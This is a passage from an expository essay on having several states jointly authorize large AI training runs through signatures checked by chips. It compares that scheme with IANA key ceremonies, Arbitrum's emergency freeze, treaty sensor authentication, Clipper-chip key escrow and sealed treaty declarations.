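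If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, independently of the others, the old rule fails in about 6% of elections and the new one in 0.12%. But any two trustees can now decrypt votes without the third. The IACR could reasonably accept that risk, because its trustees are colleagues with reputations to protect. A government would worry much more if two allied governments could act without it.

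The lost key was for decryption, so losing it made existing ballots unreadable. Losing a signing key would not invalidate approvals that chips had already accepted, but it could block every later one. The election trustees also had little reason to fake a loss, because the count was still encrypted and they did not know who had won. A state that reported losing its signing key would know which training run it was blocking.

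### An emergency vote at Arbitrum

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its Security Council has twelve members, and any nine can change the network's core programs immediately in an emergency. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service for investing ether, and left some of it on Arbitrum. Roughly sixty hours later, nine members voted to freeze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, according to a lawyer who writes as jemhs.

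According to the council's own account, Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council gave a core program the ability to impersonate the thieves' address, used this to move the ether, and restored the original program, all in a single operation. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether from its new address. Contributors prepared the instructions, and the council checked them before signing, a precaution that Bybit's deceived signers lacked. The account dates the freeze to the night of 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day, so the vote was on 20 April.

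IANA allows about sixty hours for bringing its officers to an emergency ceremony. Arbitrum's members did not have to travel, and probably spent most of their sixty hours deciding. Griff Green, a member, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" in a post that Binance (2026) reproduced. Sixty hours is less than 9% of a 29-day training run.

The council froze about a quarter of the value stolen. Within hours, the thieves reportedly moved another 75,700 ether to new addresses. Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, had a slower process. Robby Greenfield wrote in a reply to the council's statement that Aave's public votes took too long to adjust its risk settings before the damage spread.

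Several people who welcomed the freeze also asked what would stop the council from using the same power in a less clear case. The council had no published criteria for using it. The rule required nine signatures, but nine members who agreed could rewrite almost anything. Jemhs thinks the action drew less criticism than expected partly because the council knew who the thieves were, had help from law enforcement, affected nobody else and disclosed its action promptly.

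A dispute over a training run would rarely be so clear. States may agree that thieves should not keep stolen money, but still disagree about whether a model is dangerous, particularly if it belongs to one of them. Jemhs recommends public conflict-of-interest rules that bar members from voting on matters involving their own affiliates. With counted signatures, a chip could apply such a rule by ignoring the signature of the state whose developer requested the run. The major powers would probably object, but a state's approval of its own company's run is weak evidence that the run is safe.

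### Treaty data that neither side could forge

Suppose a treaty bans underground nuclear tests, and one state places an earthquake sensor on another's territory to check for them. The host could alter the readings to hide a test, and the monitoring state could invent readings to accuse the host. The host also wants to read everything the sensor sends, in case it contains information the treaty does not cover.

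*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents a solution that Sandia had developed over almost two decades. The solution links two or more authentication channels, at least one from each side, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In modern terms, each state could install a signing unit with its own private key, and a reading would count only if both units had signed it.

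The sensor has one unit from the monitor and one from the host, so neither can produce a false record alone. If it had only the monitor's unit, the monitor could use a copy of the key to forge evidence of a test, and if it had only the host's, the host could forge a record showing no test. The data need no encryption, so the host can read every message before it leaves the country. An outside arbiter can also accept the record, unless the two adversaries have forged it together.

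Simmons assumes that the sensor itself works, and that cheating consists of altering, inventing or replaying its data. A host that padded the sensor to weaken its readings would still get two valid signatures on the misleading result. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Measurement Systems* (2012), from Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, deals with the equipment by having both sides take part in choosing and testing a measuring system before they use it. The host needs confidence that the chosen system will not reveal secrets, and the monitor needs confidence that its readings will be accurate.

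AI chips could use the same arrangement to report on a training run. Two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, could each measure the FLOP total and sign the report. The host could not understate the total on its own, and the other bloc could not invent a violation. Each processor would have to measure independently, since a second signature on the first processor's false figure would add nothing.

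Requiring every signature seems more suitable for evidence than for permission. If a monitoring report is missing a signature, the other states learn that something may be wrong and can send inspectors, whereas a training run cannot start if its authorization is missing one. This advantage disappears if the chips need a complete report to renew their licences, because whoever controls one signing unit could then stop the chips by switching that unit off.

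### From cooperative holders to rival governments

A government could protect its own signing key with a ceremony like IANA's. It might keep the key in a guarded device that three of seven officers from different ministries must activate. The government would own the building and appoint the officers, as IANA does, and no rival would have to trust them. Between governments, Simmons's principle works better. Each state would sign on equipment it controls, and the chips would count the signatures.

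Officials who sign separately also don't have to meet in one country. IANA's two sites are both in the United States, and officers who need a visa must keep it valid. Among rival states, the host country could block an approval by refusing entry to enough officials.

Regular practice should carry over well. Officers use their cards at the root ceremonies every few months, whereas a state might leave its share of an emergency replacement key in a vault for ten years. The states could hold an annual drill in which they used those keys to sign a message that no chip would accept as an instruction. Anyone could check the signatures against the public keys. A state that had lost its share would find out before a crisis, and the others would learn how long it takes to assemble enough signers.

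States could also borrow the practice of signing in advance. If licences carried week numbers and the chips had trusted clocks, each state could sign 13 weekly licences at the start of a quarter, store them separately and release one a week. The state could then keep its private key offline for the rest of the quarter and still stop the chips by withholding the next licence. Someone who stole the stored licences from enough states would gain at most 13 weeks of chip use. IANA similarly holds back signatures that it makes unusually far ahead, but it is a single custodian, whereas rival states would each have to keep their own.

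The signers' agreement about their purpose is much harder to reproduce. Root officers only have to confirm that a ceremony follows its script, not decide whether the internet should have a new key. The two disruptions in 2020 were caused by a faulty lock and the COVID-19 pandemic, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if an officer refused to take part for political reasons. Arbitrum's members did face a difficult decision, but they were acting against a thief whom none of them represented.

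These institutions could also change their rules when something went wrong. IANA revised its key policy on 7 April 2020 and held the unusual ceremony 16 days later. The IACR replaced one trustee and reran its election, and Arbitrum's governance can return the frozen money. Rival governments have no higher body that can change the rules for them, and once a dispute begins, the side that benefits from the deadlock has little reason to agree to a new rule. The treaty would have to settle beforehand who replaces a missing signer and how long the others must wait, and the chips would have to carry out that decision without the missing state's signature.

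## Key escrow compared with training authorization

In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key, or the parts needed to rebuild it, and hands it over only under stated conditions, such as a court order. Like multi-state authorization, it gives official bodies power over other people's devices and relies on hardware that the owner cannot alter. The best-known attempt, the American Clipper chip of 1993, failed, and opponents of controls on AI chips cite it as a warning, as Nvidia's chief security officer did in August 2025 when arguing against built-in kill switches. The comparison is only partly fair, because an authorization key grants permissions rather than access to secrets.

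### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative encryption chip that would let the police decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt the chip and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. The White House announced the chip in April 1993, and NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made the technology a voluntary federal standard for unclassified calls, faxes and data.

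*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes the system from the government's side. Every chip had its own 80-bit device key. At the factory, a computer generated a random number of the same length and compared it with the device key bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. If the device key began 1011 and the random number 0110, the result began 1101. Comparing 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives 1011 again, but neither number alone reveals anything about the key. Under this two-of-two secret sharing scheme, NIST kept one of the two numbers for each chip and the Treasury kept the other.

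A call and a wiretap then worked as follows:

1. The two phones agree on a new key for the call, the session key.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its device key and adds its 32-bit identity number and a 16-bit checksum. It encrypts this 128-bit package, the access field, with a key common to all the chips and sends it along with the call.
3. Police who are tapping the line decrypt the access field and read the identity number.
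4. They send the number to both agencies and certify that the wiretap is lawful.
5. Each agency supplies its component. A special computer combines the two into the device key, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.

One device key was enough to decrypt both sides of a conversation. It could also decrypt every other call made with that chip, so the police had to erase it when their authority expired.

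Officers from both escrow agencies watched the chips being programmed in a secure room. If one officer had to step out, everyone left and the officers double-locked the door. They then carried the key components on floppy disks, in tamper-evident packages, to safes that needed two combinations. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so a million chips would have taken almost a year of non-stop work. AI chips would avoid this burden because nobody has to keep a secret for each one.

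### The short checksum

To stop users from leaving out the access field, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. But it did not have the sender's device key, so it could not check whether the field contained the right session key and had to rely on the checksum. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a related device that the NSA had supplied and found that a made-up field would pass about once in 65,000 tries. A patient user could therefore find a field that the other chip accepted but the police could not use.

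Denning and Smid estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes, which was too slow for a phone call but not for email. They expected production cards to prevent the search by limiting failed attempts. A longer checksum would also have worked, since finding a match for 64 bits at the same speed would have taken more than 20 billion years.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's paper the final death blow to Clipper, but Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder check. The flaw was that the receiving chip could check that an access field looked right, but not that it would let the police in. Similarly, a guarantee processor for AI chips can check the signatures on a run description, but not whether the stated purpose is true.

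### Why hardly anyone adopted it

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the escrow system. When NIST asked for public comments, only two of the 320 replies were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues, and a poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that sophisticated criminals would choose the one code the government held the keys to when they could buy others. Clipper also added a cost at a time when software could increasingly do the same job, almost for free, on a computer the customer already owned. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives an initial price of $26 for a programmed chip.

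Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen participants in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They conclude that the decisive factor was the technology industry's argument that foreign customers would reject products with escrowed keys. Not all the interviewees agreed. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave more weight to court rulings against the export controls on encryption. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's chief lawyer, thought nobody had examined the industry's argument very closely, and suggested that products sold in Turkey could have had their keys escrowed there. But the companies had some reason to worry, since the European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997.

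From 1996 the US government proposed instead that private companies hold the keys, and it let firms export stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way to recover the keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop products with key recovery. In September 1999 the government gave up its main source of leverage by removing almost all export limits on retail encryption products.

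AI developers would find it harder to avoid controls on chips than encryption users found it to avoid key escrow. Anyone could copy free encryption software, but a large training run needs physical hardware, such as 100,000 H100s. The objection about foreign customers applies in full if the United States alone holds the keys. Sharing the keys among several countries weakens that objection, although a country without a key would still have a reason to prefer chips that don't need permission.

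The dispute over access to encrypted data has continued into 2026, though governments now tend to demand access from companies instead of promoting a particular chip. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users optional cloud encryption that Apple itself cannot undo, after press reports that a secret government order required access. The US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users. In June 2025 the European Commission said it would prepare a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 to look for ways to give police lawful access.

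### Dividing a key among trustees

Clipper's two key holders were both part of the US government. Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, had proposed a more careful division in *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1992). In his scheme, users create their own key pairs, divide the private key among several trustees and prove to each trustee that its piece is genuine. The trustees can include private organisations as well as government agencies. Once every trustee has confirmed its piece, the user's public key goes into an official directory. If a court orders it, the trustees hand over the pieces and the police rebuild the private key.

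The keys from the earlier Schnorr signature example, private key 7 and public key 13, can illustrate the check. The user gives three trustees the numbers 4, 9 and 5, which add up to 18 and leave 7 when divided by 11. Each trustee raises 2 to its number and publishes the remainder after division by 23, giving 16, 6 and 9. The product of these results leaves 13 when divided by 23. This matches the public key, so the pieces must belong to it, although no trustee has learned the private key. Micali also described a version in which only some of the trustees can recover the key, which protects against lost pieces and uncooperative trustees.

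The check shows that the trustees can recover the declared key, but it doesn't rule out that the user has another. In 1995 Joe Kilian and Tom Leighton pointed out that users could hide a second, unescrowed key pair inside the approved one. Verifying a training run leaves a similar gap if the developer owns other chips.

Splitting an escrowed key among trustees protects it only until the police reassemble it. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), an updated edition of a 1997 report, identifies both the reassembled key and the system for reassembling it as new weak points. It also says that splitting a key in two at least doubles the cost of holding it. Trustees could instead decrypt each message jointly, much as FROST signers sign together, but they would have to take part in every wiretap. Jointly authorizing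 a few training runs a year is much less of a burden.

### Leaked secrets and forged permissions

Abelson and colleagues first point out that key escrow creates a second way to read a message, which the user does not control and is not supposed to notice. This removes a safeguard, because the owner of a key has the strongest reason to watch for its misuse. Authorizing a training run need not be secret, so approvals can be recorded in a public log, where each state can check for any it never gave.

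Another objection to key escrow is that it destroys forward secrecy, the property that a stolen key does not expose past conversations. A phone can provide forward secrecy by deleting the session key after each call. Under escrow, someone must keep the means of decrypting the call in case the police ask for it later. A theft after ten years of escrow could therefore expose ten years of calls.

A stolen authorization key, unlike a stolen escrow key, reveals no old secrets. Abelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between escrow agents and certification authorities, which sign statements about who owns which public key. If thieves steal a certification authority's private key, the only direct damage is that they can forge such statements, whereas a theft from an escrow agent could expose every user's secrets. States that hold authorization keys are in the same position as a certification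 authority.

A forged permission can still do permanent harm. The states can put a new public key in the chips and prevent the next unauthorized run, but they cannot recall a model that thieves have already trained and copied. A stolen signing key affects only what is signed after the theft, but this limit is therefore less reassuring for AI models than for website certificates.

The objection about old secrets would also apply if the states required every developer to deposit its code, data and saved models in encrypted form, so that inspectors could open them later. That would be key escrow, and one theft could expose the work of the whole industry. It would be safer for developers to keep the files themselves and give the states only hashes, with any tests run in a trusted cluster that erases the files afterwards.

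Authorization keys would be valuable targets, just as escrowed keys are. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) cites the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, in which many agencies lost data because they all relied on one insecure institution. An authorization scheme would have far fewer keys to guard, and thieves would have to break into several governments to steal enough of them to authorize a training run.

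Insiders are a danger in both systems. In 2004 and 2005, someone used a lawful-wiretap feature in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to tap the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Clipper's split key would have made it harder for a single corrupt official to do the same, but it offered little protection against the government as a whole, because both key holders, NIST and the Treasury, answered to the president.

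The clearest advantage of multi-state authorization over Clipper is that rival states are much less likely to join in one another's abuses. The disadvantage is that they are also more likely to refuse for selfish reasons. A state with a veto can stop a 29-day run that would use about $390 million worth of computing at the price used earlier, whereas a Clipper agency that withheld its component would have deprived the police of one wiretap.

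Abelson and colleagues also argued in the 1990s that nobody needs to escrow a signature key, because surveillance does not require it and an owner who loses a key can cancel it and get another. Anyone who holds a copy can sign in the owner's name. In 2015 they extended the warning to newer encryption methods that use the same key to hide a message and to prove who sent it, since disclosing that key lets a third party forge messages as well as read them. States should therefore not deposit copies of their signing keys with a common custodian as insurance against loss. If the chips make it hard to replace a public key, a state does need a backup of its signing key, but it can divide the backup among its own agencies.

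### Millions of users or a few data centres

The scale of the proposed escrow system was one of its worst problems. Abelson and colleagues estimated that by 2000 it might have to cover many of 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of session keys. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might request keys, as might agencies in other countries. US rules required an answer within two hours, day or night, which left little time to check whether a court order was genuine. Electronic requests would need digital signatures, so a thief who stole one police officer's signature key could request many other people's keys.

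Authorizing large runs is much easier than key escrow. Belfield estimates that there would be five to twenty a year, few enough that officials from nine states could know one another personally and spend weeks on each case. The states could also keep their keys offline and split them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2015 that security engineers would normally protect keys as valuable as escrowed ones in these ways, but that the demand for rapid access made both impractical.

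Operating licences lose much of this advantage. In the earlier example with a million chips, the security blocks would send about 23,000 requests a second, so the states could not examine them or keep their keys offline. Signing weekly licences in advance would be closer to the rare, deliberate decisions that make run authorization manageable.

The objection about complexity applies to some designs more than others. Abelson and colleagues observed that most escrow proposals, including the NSA's, had weaknesses that emerged after they were first implemented. They later reported that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to allow government wiretaps, it found security problems in every one submitted. A circuit that only checks signatures is comparatively simple, and phones have used similar checks for years. Guarantee processors that count FLOP across 100,000 chips and repeat samples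 of the work would be far more complicated, and nobody has tested them on that scale, so their designers should expect to find serious flaws.

Escrow would also have burdened everyone who used encryption, including the many people whose messages the police would never want to read. Chip controls would affect far fewer people and organizations, but unless a baseline amount of computation were exempt from licensing, they could still burden hospitals and companies that never train a large model.

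### New purposes and other countries

Many opponents of Clipper expected the voluntary standard to become compulsory. The government replied in the Federal Register that it would not propose new laws to limit encryption. But according to Jarvis and Martin, the FBI had already argued in a classified 1992 report for a ban on encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. So the opponents' suspicion was reasonable, even though the ban was never imposed.

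Controls on AI chips could expand in the same way. Hardware that stops unapproved runs above 10^26 FLOP could also enforce trade sanctions or block models that a government finds politically inconvenient. Fixing the size limit permanently in the chip could prevent this, but states need some way to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, and any power to extend the controls could be misused. Requiring more signatures to change the controls' scope than to approve a run would help, as would publishing every change.

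In 2015 Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data. They asked whether messages between the United States and China would need keys escrowed with both governments, whether any single agent could satisfy both, and whether both would have to approve each request. Requiring both to approve a wiretap would be absurd, because neither government would ask the other for permission to investigate the other's spies. Training authorization differs from key escrow in that its purpose is to require approval from both rivals.

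That makes shared control more plausible for AI training than for encryption, but it does not settle which other countries should hold keys. Abelson and colleagues asked who would decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to join an access scheme. Excluding a country from an authorization scheme on those grounds would be just as contentious, and the excluded country might respond by making its own chips.

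### Sealed treaty declarations

Arms control offers a form of escrow that suits rival states better. A state negotiating disarmament may refuse to list its weapons sites at the outset, because an enemy could use the list to choose bombing targets. But if the state reveals the sites gradually, it can change the list along the way. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the state submit a complete, sealed declaration at the start and open it in stages. The paper's example is the possible denuclearization of North Korea.

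A simple version could use the hash functions described earlier:

1. The state writes an entry for each site and adds a long random number to it.
2. It hashes each entry with its random number and gives the hashes to the other side.
3. At each stage of the agreement, it reveals some entries and their random numbers.
4. The other side checks them against the hashes and sends inspectors to the sites.

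The random numbers prevent the other side from guessing a site's coordinates and testing the guess by hashing it. The hashes commit the state to its original list, so it cannot add a site after someone else finds it.

States could use the same method for data centres. Suppose a state has 20 large data centres and leaves two off its sealed list. If other governments independently locate five of the 20 at random, from satellite images or power use, they have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the missing two. They can then ask the state to open the entry for that site, which it cannot do because the list has no such entry. An honest state would have to reveal only the entries for sites that the others had already found.

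Unlike Clipper's agencies, the other states hold nothing that can open the declaration, so a spy who steals their copy learns no locations. But the declaring state can refuse to open the next entry. The refusal would be obvious, but the other states would still not know where the remaining sites were. They could ask the declaring state to leave the unsealed entries with a neutral trustee, who would release them on agreed conditions. That would be ordinary escrow, and the trustee would hold the same list of targets that the state was afraid to hand over.
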